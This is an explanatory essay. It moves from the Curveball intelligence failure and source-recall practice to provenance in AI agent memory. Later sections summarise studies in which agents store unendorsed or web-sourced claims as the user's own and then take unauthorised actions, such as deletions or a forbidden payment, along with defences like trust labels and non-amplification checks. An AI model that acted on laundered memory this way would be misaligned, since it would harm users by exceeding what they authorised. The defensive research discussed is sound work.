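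That reasoning is wrong. Good hiding places can make a failed search almost worthless as evidence, but they can't turn it into evidence that the plants exist. Suppose a search would miss well-hidden plants nine times in ten. A search for plants that don't exist will always fail, so a failed search multiplies the odds that the plants exist by 0.9 ÷ 1, or 0.9. Twenty independent failed searches multiply the odds by about 0.12.

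### How the agencies described him

The estimate described Curveball as "an Iraqi defector deemed credible" by the intelligence agencies. According to *Case Study*, the agencies apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible. Most readers would have taken the phrase as a judgement of the man himself. The estimate didn't mention that no American agency had been able to question him, or that the BND had trouble handling him.

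The descriptions that the Commission quotes contain no letter or number from the Admiralty code. If evaluators had applied NATO's 2003 definitions when Curveball first appeared, they would have had to give him an F, because nobody had used him before. His early reports might have earned a 3, since mobile plants fitted Iraq's habit of hiding weapons from inspectors, but not a 1, because they had no independent support.

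Curveball's almost 100 reports would not have justified raising his grade from F to C or B, because nobody had confirmed any of his important claims. Where satellite pictures agreed with his descriptions of buildings, they didn't show what went on inside. An F3 would at least have warned readers that nobody knew whether they could trust him, which the word "credible" concealed.

### Three sources who seemed to agree

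The agencies attributed the judgement on mobile plants to multiple sources. Three other people had reported something similar, each of them once.

| Source | What he reported | What happened to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Seven mobile plants, one in production since 1997 (almost 100 reports) | The CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled everything in 2004 |
| Another asylum seeker | Transportable facilities for making biological weapons (June 2001) | He contradicted it in October 2003, but Defense HUMINT had not recalled it by 2005 |
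| A defector supplied by the Iraqi National Congress | A decision in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories (March 2002) | Defense HUMINT called him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall the report |
| A source whose informant the Americans could not identify | Fermentation units on trucks and railway cars | The foreign service that passed it on refused to say where it came from |

The Iraqi National Congress (INC), led by Ahmad Chalabi, was an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Its defector, an Iraqi major, described research laboratories, while Curveball described production plants, so the major would have been weak support for Curveball even if he had been honest. The asylum seeker described a site near Baghdad where the Iraqis were supposedly filling warheads. When satellites could not find the equipment, analysts again assumed that Iraq had hidden it.

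With the illustrative figures from the port, four independent reports would have raised a 20 per cent chance to about 98 per cent, and Curveball alone would have raised it to 50. An analyst who counted four sources and then struck out the INC's major would still have been left with 94 per cent. Withdrawing the major's report would therefore not have been enough. Somebody also had to point out that Curveball was supplying nearly all of the evidence. When a CIA executive assistant looked into this in December 2002, he realised that without Curveball the biological case had one other human source and "not much more".

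The idea of mobile plants had some history in Iraq. In 1995 UN inspectors found Iraqi documents about mobile fermentation, and in 1996 an Iraqi general told them he had once proposed mobile production. Analysts saw this as support for Curveball. But a liar could also easily pick up an idea that Iraqi officials had discussed and inspectors had then asked about. Several liars could tell much the same story without having met, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

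### A fabrication notice that missed its readers

A fabrication notice warns a report's readers that its source has probably invented information. Defense HUMINT sent one out about the INC's major nine months before Powell's speech, and Powell used his information anyway. It happened like this:

1. In February 2002, INC representatives in Washington introduced the major to the DIA. The officer who questioned him thought that some of his information seemed accurate, that much of it seemed embellished, and that somebody had coached him.
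2. In March, Defense HUMINT sent out his report on mobile laboratories. It called him a first-time reporter "who is considered reliable" and added that he had passed a polygraph test. It left out the questioner's doubts.
3. In April, the CIA informed its readers that Defense HUMINT had dropped the major because it suspected him of fabricating.
4. In May, Defense HUMINT issued the fabrication notice. It did not recall the March report or attach the notice to the electronic copy, so anyone who opened the report still read that he was reliable.
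5. In July, an intelligence officer passed on the doubts about him to a senior State Department official. In the same month, analysts began using his information again.
6. In October, the agencies used it in their joint estimate, where they described him as a defector associated with the INC.
7. On 2 and 3 February 2003, a Defense HUMINT division chief who knew about the notice attended the meetings that checked Powell's speech. He didn't object, because he did not realise that the information came from the same man.
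8. On 4 February, the officer who had met Curveball pointed out in an e-mail to a CIA task force that one of the speech's sources was a known fabricator. Powell cited the major the next day.

The description in step 2 was wrong from the start, because the major was a first-time reporter and should have been graded F. The polygraph result was also weak support. The DIA later learned from the examiner that the test had not fully covered some areas.

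Step 4 did the most damage. Because Defense HUMINT issued the notice as a separate document, every analyst had to remember it and recognise which reports came from the man named in the notice, which was not always clear from the text. The division chief's silence shows how hard this was even for someone who had seen the notice and was at the relevant meeting. According to *Case Study*, he had not reviewed the information in the speech beforehand, but a system that relies on officials to read the right material before a meeting will eventually fail.

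### Who warned whom

Doubts about Curveball also circulated inside the CIA before the speech, and people there still disagree about how far up they got. The main witness is Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations. He says he asked a BND representative over lunch, in late September or early October 2002, whether American officers could talk to Curveball. By his account, the representative replied that Curveball was crazy, had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment. Drumheller says he passed this to his superiors, his staff and WINPAC, but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other evidence for mobile plants.

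On 19 December the executive assistant of John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, held a meeting to decide how far to trust Curveball. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued that nobody had vetted him. She pointed out that his reporting had improved suspiciously over time and then declined once he had permission to stay in Germany. She thought the corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described. A WINPAC analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The assistant regarded this analyst as the expert on the case and sided with her. In his summary the next day, he wrote that the agencies had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review", but noted that the BND might be downgrading its own opinion.

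The Germans again refused access on 20 December but agreed that the US government could use the information publicly if it protected the source. According to Prados, the CIA's Berlin station also forwarded a letter from the head of the BND to Tenet. Tenet writes that the letter went to Drumheller, that he himself never received it, and that he was told only that the Germans had cleared the material. In late January the station reported that no one had been able to verify Curveball's information, and urged headquarters to think hard before using it.

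Drumheller says that he then warned McLaughlin in person, and that McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." He also says that Tenet telephoned him around midnight before the speech, and that he told Tenet then that the German reporting had problems. Tenet agrees that he called, but says it was earlier in the evening, that he only wanted a telephone number, and that they didn't discuss Curveball. McLaughlin doesn't remember the meeting with Drumheller and found nothing about it on his calendar. Tenet and McLaughlin both say they would never have let Powell use material they knew to be doubtful. When asked several years later, the BND representative denied calling Curveball a fabricator. He said he had only warned that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify.

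McLaughlin's best argument is that if a German official had said in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, CIA officers should have written a formal notice at once and withdrawn some or all of the reports, and nobody did. By McLaughlin's account, nobody objected when the estimate came out, or told him or Tenet after the speech that the material was unreliable. This is a serious point against Drumheller's division, which could have written a warning in October.

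Henoch did object in December, though, in an e-mail and at the meeting. She remembers James Pavitt, who headed the CIA's operations directorate, where she worked, telling her that judging Curveball was the analysts' job. That answer would have left her few people to appeal to. Pavitt doesn't recall the conversation but told the Commission he would have agreed with the sentiment.

Several colleagues support Drumheller's account of January. Henoch and Pavitt remember him telling them, around the time of the speech, that he had raised the matter with McLaughlin. Another officer remembers Drumheller worrying aloud about the speech, and says that he e-mailed one of McLaughlin's aides about it. These memories make it unlikely that Drumheller invented the story after the war, but they all go back to him, so they don't independently confirm what he said to McLaughlin or what McLaughlin replied.

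The Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard the details. It found that the criticism grew milder as officials wrote it down and passed it up the hierarchy, and the documents and recollections support this. Drumheller says he heard the word "fabricator" at lunch. Henoch wrote in an e-mail before the December meeting that Curveball had been "embellishing, a bit". The summary of the meeting mentioned "legitimate questions". McLaughlin remembers only that his assistant mentioned some issues in passing and that the analyst strongly assured him the reporting was good. The warning could have been lost this way even if everyone in the chain was fairly honest.

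The Commission found no evidence that CIA leaders passed the doubts to Powell. Some officers may also have stopped thinking that the doubts mattered. When the officer who had met Curveball sent his e-mail on 4 February, a deputy task force chief offered to talk, but wrote that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". The deputy chief later said he had got this impression from newspapers.

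### How the story fell apart

Powell told the Security Council on 5 February 2003 that other sources had corroborated an eyewitness account of the mobile plants. American and allied forces invaded Iraq in March, and in April and May they found two trailers that looked like the plants Curveball had described. When officials showed him photographs, he pointed to components that he said were similar. In May the CIA and DIA published a paper identifying the trailers as mobile weapons plants, but the State Department's intelligence bureau objected within days. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to produce hydrogen.

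Investigators in Iraq then questioned the people around Curveball, which nobody had been able to do from a distance. The men he had named as designers of the mobile plants did not know who he was. His former supervisors said that his office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began there. Relatives said that he was abroad in 1998 when the accident supposedly killed 12 workers, and travel records later confirmed this.

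By the end of October 2003, the analysts doing this work had told the head of the Survey Group that Curveball's reporting was "all false". The CIA took another seven months to withdraw it. Its inspector general found three main reasons for the delay. Senior managers wanted to wait until the Survey Group had finished, the agency was still trying to interview Curveball, and the managers of the biological weapons analysts were struggling to resolve disagreements among their staff. WINPAC analysts told the Commission that managers also worried about how withdrawing the reporting would look to the CIA's leaders and to officials in Washington.

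CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. They asked him about the wall at Djerf al-Naddaf, which was about six feet high and would have stopped any trailer, and he could not or would not explain it. In May the CIA formally judged his reporting fabricated. It thought he had probably lied to gain permanent asylum, a motive that was obvious from the day he arrived in Munich.

### Was this circular reporting?

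Most of what went wrong with Curveball was that American agencies relied on one man without finding out who he was, though people often use the case as an example of circular reporting. Checking his employment and travel would have exposed him. Counting the origins of the reports would have shown only that he was a single source, which the agencies had already stated in their December 2000 report.

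The three supporting sources provided false corroboration, though nothing shows that any of them copied Curveball. Defense HUMINT thought the INC's major was lying, and the asylum seeker later recanted. An analyst could have established that all four sources had separate origins and still have been badly misled, because she also needed to know how likely each of them was to tell this story if it was false.

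Real circularity occurred in two places. First, several foreign services received Curveball's reports, and at a meeting in 2001 the participating services judged his core reporting reliable. McLaughlin's assistant listed foreign services' judgements among the evidence for trusting Curveball, but their agreement couldn't confirm his account because they were judging the same man's reports. Second, the Commission thought that extensive sharing between Western services helped explain why they seemed unanimous about Iraq.

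Investigators suspected that the trailers were weapons plants partly because they resembled what Curveball had described. Curveball then looked at pictures of the trailers and agreed that they matched his description, but this added no evidence because he was vouching for his own story.

Milton Leitenberg, a researcher on biological weapons, suggested in the newsletter Secrecy News that the story of the mobile laboratories might have travelled in a much larger circle. Scott Ritter, then a UN weapons inspector, met Chalabi twice in London in 1998 and told him that he suspected Iraq had such laboratories. Ritter later said, "We made that up!" On this theory, Chalabi could have passed the idea to Curveball, who told the Germans, who told the Americans. If the CIA had earlier asked Ritter to look for mobile laboratories, it would have received its own idea back as intelligence.

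The dates fit, since Ritter's talks with Chalabi were more than a year before Curveball reached Munich. But Leitenberg presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence that Chalabi or his people ever met Curveball. The CIA's post-war investigations found no connection between Curveball and the INC, and the Commission accepted that finding. Leitenberg also counts two of the three supporting defectors as the INC's, while the Commission identifies only one. The difference may come from the other INC source in the estimate, who had reported on a nuclear facility.

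A simpler explanation is that Iraqis had discussed mobile production themselves, so an Iraqi engineer who wanted asylum didn't need Chalabi to give him the idea. The larger circle is still possible, but on the published evidence it is too unlikely to justify describing the Curveball case as an INC operation.

### A British withdrawal

Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) had a similar problem with a source of its own. In September 2002, when the British government published its paper on Iraq's weapons, SIS issued two reports from a new source who claimed that Iraq had stepped up its production of chemical and biological agents. Lord Butler's review thought the Ministry of Defence's experts should have seen the report that influenced the paper, because they could have commented on it.

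According to the Iraq Inquiry, one of the reports mentioned nerve agents in glass containers, and somebody pointed out that chemical munitions don't normally use glass but that a popular film had shown something like it. By February 2003, SIS had concluded that the source was lying. It didn't tell the prime minister's office, and it didn't formally withdraw the reports until July, about four months after the invasion.

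SIS was handling this case itself, so it couldn't blame a partner service for refusing access, as the CIA could with Curveball. It knew enough to warn its readers before the war but didn't. Defense HUMINT handled the INC's major better, sending out its notice within about three months of meeting him, but it left the report itself untouched, and readers in Washington were misled in much the same way as those in London.

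### What a working recall needs

A recall has to change the report itself, so that anyone who opens it sees the warning first. Defense HUMINT now does this by reissuing a fabricator's reports with the warning attached. The original text should stay below it, because investigators will need it to find out what else the source influenced, and because a service sometimes recalls a report that turns out to be true.

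Readers also have to be able to recognise the source without knowing his name. If the major had carried the same code number in the March report, the notice, the estimate and the draft of Powell's speech, the Defense HUMINT official could have found him with a simple search. Each rewritten version has to keep the number. A speech can call him "an Iraqi major who defected", but the staff who check it need the number too. Analysts could also have used it to see whether ten reports came from one man or from ten.

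Recalling a report is much harder once other people have built on it. When the Commission reported in 2005, the agencies had no way to look up which assessments and briefings relied on a particular source. American analysts now have to write endnotes that provide much of that information, but somebody still has to follow them past the first document. One senior analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had little of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons pushed them the other way, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. A recall that stopped at the biological assessments would have left the chemical ones overconfident, even though Curveball had told the agencies nothing significant about chemical weapons.

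When a source is withdrawn, analysts should therefore rework each affected conclusion without that source's reporting. Very little would have remained of the conclusion about mobile plants. For a claim with good independent support, the recall might change the probability by a few points, and analysts should say so to keep readers from throwing out the whole assessment.

Somebody also needs the authority to issue a warning before the case is settled. Defense HUMINT and Pavitt both left the judgement on Curveball to the analysts, who relied on the apparent quality of his information. The BND, which knew him best, would not vouch for it. A single named official could have suspended his reports in October 2002 and told readers that the agencies were checking him, without proving that he was a liar. If he had turned out to be honest, the official could have lifted the suspension. The same official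 should keep a list of everyone who received the reports, including allied services and speechwriters, and ask each to confirm that they have received the warning and changed anything that relied on the reports.

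## What an agent's memory entry should record about its source

A recall can reach everything that relied on a bad source only if each later document still identifies that source. An AI agent's notes seldom do. In the earlier example, an agent read a forum post and wrote "library does not support old format" in its notes without naming the post. Someone who later learns that the post was wrong has no way to find the note that relied on it.

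### How a note loses its origin

During a session, an agent's input contains what the user said, what tools returned, the contents of files and the model's own remarks. The program that runs the model tags each piece with a role, such as user, tool or assistant. When the session ends or becomes too long for the model's input, a model condenses everything into a few sentences and usually drops the tags. The summary may then present "the user wants to keep the old format", which the user said, and "the parser causes the crash", which the model guessed, as facts.

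In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured the errors made at this step. They generated long conversations between 20 invented users and an assistant, along with a list of about 15,000 facts that a memory system should store. None of the five systems they could measure scored above 62 per cent for the accuracy of its entries. Most of the errors were in entries that matched no fact on the list, since 82 to 92 per cent of those that did match one were accurate.

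The conversations also included false details that the assistant brought up and the user never confirmed. In the shorter set of conversations, the systems stored between 19 and 55 per cent of these. Memobase stored the smallest share, but it also stored only 15 per cent of the facts it should have, so it avoided false entries partly by storing very little. Another model, GPT-4o, did all the scoring.

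Tentative wording is lost along with the source. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts. In ten constructed cases, both products rewrote every tentative remark as a firm statement. For instance, a user's mention that a colleague had been promoted became a record of her access rights. A store that kept each message word for word did this in none of the cases. These are small tests by one researcher, but the change is clear because the original remark can be compared with the stored version.

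The largest test, in *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), used 350 pairs of scripted conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states something directly, such as where he lives. In the other, the same claim comes only from a weaker source, such as a third-party report, and the user never endorses it. The researchers tested seven sets of note-writing instructions, most of them based on widely used memory systems, with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims from weaker sources were stored in notes that made them look like the user's own statements, facts or standing rules. The remaining combination stored none of the weakly sourced claims.

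On average, the models kept only 26 per cent of the weakly sourced claims, and about two thirds of those lost the limits that their source should have imposed. When the researchers told the models which passage to keep, they kept 84 per cent, but about two thirds still lost their limits. A further instruction to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement reduced the share that lost their limits to about one in eight. Better instructions therefore help considerably, but an agent that writes hundreds of notes would still mislabel dozens of them.

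A note without its source can be worse than no note. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), four of eight models confidently gave the wrong answer when their memory kept a wrong conclusion but not its source, though they could have declined to answer. Models on an agent benchmark recovered the right action 60 to 100 per cent of the time when the source stayed in memory, and at most 14 per cent of the time without it.

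### Keeping reports apart from inferences

An agent that followed the analysts' rule would store the source's exact words, a claim that goes no further than those words, and the model's own conclusion in a separate field. The program that runs the tool should copy the exact words and record where they came from, because the model might paraphrase them. Only the model can write the claim and the conclusion.

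The model's most likely mistake is to write its own conclusion in the claim field, much as an officer might include information from an intercepted call in the body of a source's report. A program can check that the quoted words appear in the source, but not that the claim follows from them. Kwon also points out that exact wording preserves doubt only when the source expressed some, so an entry that quotes a confident but false statement will show no doubt.

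*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system that keeps raw conversations, files and documents apart from the memory it distils from them, and sourced facts apart from inferences it may revise. Each distilled item has a timestamp, a pointer to its evidence and one of five origins (scan, inference, document, dialogue or manual entry). The system may cite only items it opened while answering the question, and it should give no answer if it can't support one this way.

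Zhu and Wu write that this structurally excludes fabrication, which overstates what it does. The program can guarantee that the model opened a cited item, but the model still judges whether the item supports the answer. An agent could open the forum post, cite it, and still claim that the library's makers had announced the change.

The system answered 95.6 per cent of questions correctly on LongMemEval, a 500-question test of memory across many conversations, and 93.6 per cent on a similar test called LoCoMo. On LongMemEval it was 0.73 percentage points, or about four questions, ahead of the next best published result. That lead is weak evidence that the system is better, because Zhu and Wu ran it only once and took the competitors' figures from other people's tests. They also didn't test the system without its provenance fields. The results show that an agent can keep these records and still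 do very well, but not that the records improved its answers.

Evidence from a second design is somewhat better. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores verbatim passages, search cues (such as names and dates) and claims as different types of record. Every claim must link to at least one passage, and only claims can serve as facts in an answer, so a search that finds a name or a passage can contribute only through the claims linked to it. On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about very long conversations, the system averaged 48.3 points and the best competitor 40.7. Some of the larger gains were on questions where the right response was to admit that the answer was missing (37.5 points against 25.0) and questions about contradictions (32.3 against 20.6), where a record of who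 said what should help. On LoCoMo's multi-hop questions, which require combining several passages, the model that judged the answers gave some competitors higher marks.

An agent can also keep several candidate conclusions instead of committing to one. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a store that does this and gives each conclusion a confidence. From the forum post, the agent might store both "the new version dropped the old format" and "this user's file was damaged". This is a sensible way to record a guess if the confidences are accurate. Zhu and Wu's system also attaches confidences, but they leave matching those to actual success rates for future work.

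### Labelling where a claim came from

The source's grade needs a separate field, written by a different author. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) want to stop an agent from treating something it read on a web page as something its user told it. Each of their memory entries holds the text, its source, a trust level, a history of rewritings, risk labels, and a flag for anything derived from outside material. The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system.

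The model writes only the entry's text. The platform fills in the other fields from its own records of where each input arrived, and the model cannot change them. If the model writes "the user confirmed this" in a note, the trust level does not change. It rises only when the platform records a confirmation from the user for the same action and target.

The central rule, called non-amplification, is that a claim inherits no more authority than the least authoritative source that supports it. Suppose the agent combines a forum post with a remark by the user and notes that it should delete an old settings file. The advice to delete came from the forum, so the claim gets the level "external" even though the rest of the note came from the user.

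When the agent later proposes an action, a fixed program finds the entries that supplied the action's details and compares their lowest trust level with the level the action requires. External material is enough for the agent to look something up, but purchases, password changes and deletions require the user's confirmation. The agent can therefore remember and mention the forum's advice, but can't delete the file on that advice alone.

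Xu and colleagues report that this check stopped every unauthorised high-risk action in all tests with intact labels, including one with 3,680 web pages, and blocked few or none of the actions that users had confirmed. This follows largely from the design, since the check lets a risky action through only with a recorded confirmation and the unauthorised test cases had none. Their tests with damaged labels are more informative. When a fifth of the provenance fields were missing, the check still stopped every unauthorised action but let through only 81 per cent of the legitimate ones. When a tenth of the confirmations were forged, about 9 per cent of the unauthorised actions succeeded. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence depends on the quality of the platform's records.

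The rule also has to apply to each claim separately. Zhan and colleagues tried a cruder version that gave every note the lowest level found anywhere in the conversation. It reduced unauthorised actions to 5 per cent, but authorised ones fell to 5 per cent too, because nearly every conversation contains some tool output.

Trust levels of this kind are permissions, and an agent would be wrong to use them as estimates of truth. If the library's documentation and a forum post both support a claim, the rule gives the claim the forum's lower level. This is prudent when the agent is deciding whether to delete a file, because a harmful detail could have come from the forum. But a forum post that repeats a claim doesn't make it less likely to be true. The order of the levels causes a similar problem. Xu and colleagues rank user history above trusted tools, though a test run is better evidence about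 a library than a user's recollection. Zhan and colleagues rank the assistant's own statements above all tool output, so a model's guess would outrank the official documentation, though they state that their labels do not rank truth. An agent that needs both permissions and estimates of truth should store them in separate fields, as the Admiralty code does with its letter and number.

### How models respond to labels

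A label is useful only if it changes how the model that reads it behaves. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models notes containing claims the models had no authority to act on, and varied how the notes described the source.

| What the note contained | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source described in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
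| The claim alone, with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in the text, and a separate label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When a memory entry held only the claim, the models acted almost equally often whether or not the action was authorised. Describing the source in a sentence helped a little. A separate label helped a great deal, without making the models too cautious to complete authorised tasks. A general warning that memory might be unreliable roughly halved authorised and unauthorised actions alike, so it didn't help the models tell them apart. With the label, six of the seven models acted on at most 1.7 per cent of unauthorised claims, but GPT-5.4 mini still acted on 33 per cent with the label alone.

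Xu and colleagues also found that describing a note's source in the text did little to prevent unauthorised actions. Without the separate check, notes with readable source descriptions still led to such actions 97 per cent of the time in one set of constructed cases and 100 per cent in another.

Kwon's results are less encouraging about labels. Five models decided on access requests with a false statement about somebody's clearance in their input. It made almost no difference whether the statement had no source or was attributed to "a user" or a system of record, except that Claude Haiku granted fewer requests when the source was a user. Tentative wording mattered much more. The models granted 81 per cent of the requests when the statement was firm, but four of the five granted none when it began with "rumor has it". Tagging an entry as "unverified" worked for some models and did nothing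 for others. An explicit instruction not to trust the entry made every model refer every request to a human, even when the entry was correct.

The two studies' results probably differ because an authority label specifies what a model may do with a claim, while "unverified" doesn't specify how the model should treat it. Kwon also tested mostly older or smaller models, and GPT-5.4 mini's results suggest that size matters. Until a study tests both kinds of label on the same models, an agent's designer should state the doubt in the claim itself as well as in a separate field, and have a program enforce any important rules.

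These experiments measure permission to act. Tests of whether models believe better sources more are closer to the purpose of the Admiralty code. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from invented sources in *Whose Facts Win?*. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference, which is a problem for any memory that holds the same claim several times. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for how models respond to cues about reliability and independence, and warns that responding to a cue is different from being right.

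### Models as graders

*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) puts the six-by-six scale into formal logic, but there seems to be no published test of whether language models assign the scale's grades consistently. Human evaluators disagreed on about half the numbers, so a model would not have to be very consistent to match them. A model at its most predictable setting may also give the same wrong grade every time.

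The closest evidence concerns an easier task, which is finding who said something without judging whether they are reliable. Zhan and colleagues gave models a stored note together with the original conversation and asked which message mainly supported the note. A fixed rule then turned the speaker's role into an authority label. With the best model, Qwen3.7-Max, the labels matched the reference labels for 98.7 per cent of 4,453 notes and gave too much authority to 0.6 per cent. In a test that ran from conversation to action, these labels cut unauthorised actions from 59 in 350 cases to none, while authorised actions went from 139 to 140.

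Xu and colleagues got much worse results when they asked a model to infer an entry's source from memory alone before acting. A strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive version let through 98 per cent of the unauthorised ones. Further reasoning does not recover a source that the entry has lost, so the label has to be added while the conversation is still available.

A model could also grade a source from what it learned in training. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models which read both images and text have built-in judgments of news outlets' credibility, which partly disagree with a third-party rating service. The test covered only eight outlets, and the rating service is contested. The 2003 definitions base a B on a record of checked reports, whereas a model's B would come from its impression of a name.

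An agent's own inferences are the hardest source to grade. Intelligence services can have someone other than the collector grade a report, but an agent that infers that the library dropped the old format would be grading its own inference. It will probably give the inference a high grade, because it has just found the argument convincing. A later session using the same model is likely to find the argument convincing too, and may mistake the earlier grade for independent confirmation. Grading with a different model should help somewhat, though models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

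It seems safer not to let the agent grade itself. The program can mark an entry as an inference whenever no user statement or tool output contains the claim, and count how many such entries turn out to be right. If later tests settled 50 of the agent's past inferences about software and 35 were right, a new one would start at about 70 per cent confidence, before anyone looks at the details. That figure is based on results, but it may still be off, because an agent mostly tests the notes it needs or doubts, and those may be less reliable than most.

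### What a grade adds to a pointer

Analysts need source grades partly because intelligence services hide their sources. An agent usually doesn't need to hide its sources, so its notes can point to the original, such as a forum post, and a later session can read it and judge its reliability.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, tested how much such a pointer helps. Their system, WikiTrace, stores short lessons from an agent's past tasks. Each lesson links to a summary of why the task succeeded or failed and to the full record of what the agent did. Across eight sets of tasks, including simulated household chores and work with apps, agents averaged 90.2 points with the linked lessons, 87.0 with the same lessons unlinked, and 79.5 with no memory. Memory can also make an agent fail at a task it could already do. This happened on 4.5 per cent of such tasks with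 the links and 6.5 per cent without them. A model classified the failures and attributed 13 to wrong or misapplied lessons with the links and 26 without them.

The agents with links were also told to consult the original record when a lesson lacked detail, conflicted with another or came from a failed task. The comparison agents were not, so some of the gain may come from that instruction. The agents with links opened the records in only 22 per cent of runs on easy text-based tasks and 44 per cent on hard ones. An agent with hundreds of notes can't reread every source, so it needs some way to choose which to check. WikiTrace does this by marking lessons that came from failed tasks, which is a crude form of source grading.

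A pointer should also lead to the sources that support a claim, which may be far fewer than those that influenced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, draws this distinction. An old false note can influence what an agent does, but it isn't evidence for anything. If the agent links its conclusion to every page it had open, a later reader will find ten sources where one would do, and will probably check none. No benchmark in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain from source to final action.

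Adding a grade to a pointer can help, mainly by letting an agent or a program decide quickly. A program can compare trust levels but can't read a forum post with judgement. A label also survives if the page disappears, although storing a copy solves that problem better. For these purposes a plain source type, such as "official documentation" or "outside web page", works better than a letter, because the platform can assign it without judgement. Letters from A to E become useful only when they are based on a record of checks. The distinction between a proven bad source (E) and an untested one (F) would be worth keeping.

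The number from 1 to 6 adds less, because the notes that an agent would judge a claim against may change every hour. An entry that records what was checked, how and when gives a later session the reasons that a number would leave out. The agent can also often repeat a check, such as trying to open a file, more easily than an analyst can send somebody back to look inside the crates.

### One entry, written badly and well

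Suppose a user complained in the forum post that a project file would not open after an upgrade to version 4.2. The bad entry in the table is the one from the earlier example.

| Field | Bad entry | Good entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Library does not support old format | A forum user reports that version 4.2 would not open a project file in the old format | Model |
| Exact words | Missing | "Since 4.2 my old project won't open. Maybe they dropped the format?" | Program, by copying |
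| Origin | Missing | Saved copy of the forum page, third post | Program |
| Source type | Missing | Outside web page, author unknown | Program |
| Dates | Missing | Posted 14 May, read 9 September | Program |
| Inference | Written as the claim | Version 4.2 may have dropped the old format, or the user's file may be damaged | Model |
| Checks | Missing | None. Opening the sample file in the test folder would settle it | Model proposes, program records results |
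| Permitted use | Missing | Background only. Not enough to convert or delete the user's files | Program, by a fixed rule |

The bad entry presented one person's trouble with one file as a fact about every version of the library. It also dropped his "maybe", which Kwon's results suggest is the word most likely to make a later session careful. The good entry quotes his doubt exactly and clearly separates the agent's own explanation from what he said.

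The good entry is more than ten times as long, and an agent that loaded hundreds like it would fill its input with old forum posts. The agent can load just the claim, the source type and the checks at the start of a session, and open the rest when a decision depends on it. It won't need the rest if it only has to print a file. If it is about to convert a thousand of the user's files, it will see that the claim came from an outside web page and that no checks are recorded, and it can try the sample file first.

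## How an agent can count confirmations and withdraw false entries

The agent that read the forum post about version 4.2 will keep writing about the old file format. Its later notes can make the first guess look confirmed, even though nobody else has mentioned it.

### Three notes from one forum post

Suppose the agent's first note is the cautious inference from the good entry. At the end of the session, a model summarizes the day's work. A week later, in a new session, the agent reads the summary and plans an upgrade.

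| Note | Text | Written from |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 9 September | Version 4.2 may have dropped the old format | The forum post |
| Session summary, 9 September | Version 4.2 dropped the old format | The inference |
| Upgrade plan, 16 September | Convert all old project files first, because 4.2 can't open them | The summary |

In October the user asks whether to convert a thousand old files, and a search of the agent's memory returns all three notes. The inference came from one person's trouble with one file, the summary from the inference, and the plan from the summary, so the agent has produced circular reporting by itself. The notes are consistent with each other, and the plan makes it seem that somebody has already looked into the question. Without the last column of the table, a later session can't find out that the notes have a single origin.

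Suppose the agent gave the claim a 10 per cent chance before it read the post, and that such a complaint is three times as likely if the library has dropped the format as if it hasn't. By the odds rule for independent reports, one complaint raises the chance to 25 per cent, so the agent should try the sample file first. If it counts the three notes as three complaints, it gets 75 per cent and may well convert the files. A complaint from another user about a different file, written without seeing the first post, would be a second origin and raise the chance to 50 per cent.

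The model's training may also seem to support the claim that the library dropped the format. That support could come from the release notes or from the same forum thread, and nobody can tell which, so the agent shouldn't count it as another origin.

An agent can also confirm its own mistakes when it writes down lessons from a task. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) calls this the self-confirmation trap and gives the example of a travel agent that is not allowed to use travel certificates to pay for booking changes. The agent tries anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and retry. In the next session, the agent will read this advice as experience, though the advice still recommends the forbidden payment.

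### An agent that keeps reading its own answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured what happens when an agent does this for longer. Their agent was asked 150 times for the same figure about an invented company, which no model could have learned in training. Its memory began with ten records, some with the true figure and the rest with one digit wrong. At each step the agent received eight records picked at random, answered the question, and added its answer as a new record. It never deleted anything, and nobody warned it that records might be wrong.

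In 220 runs with five fairly small models, nine of the ten starting records were false. At the end, 173 of the stores were more than half false, 39 were less than a third false, and eight were in between. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o are larger but now older models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs, and GPT-4o did in 14 of 20. The researchers had predicted fewer than half.

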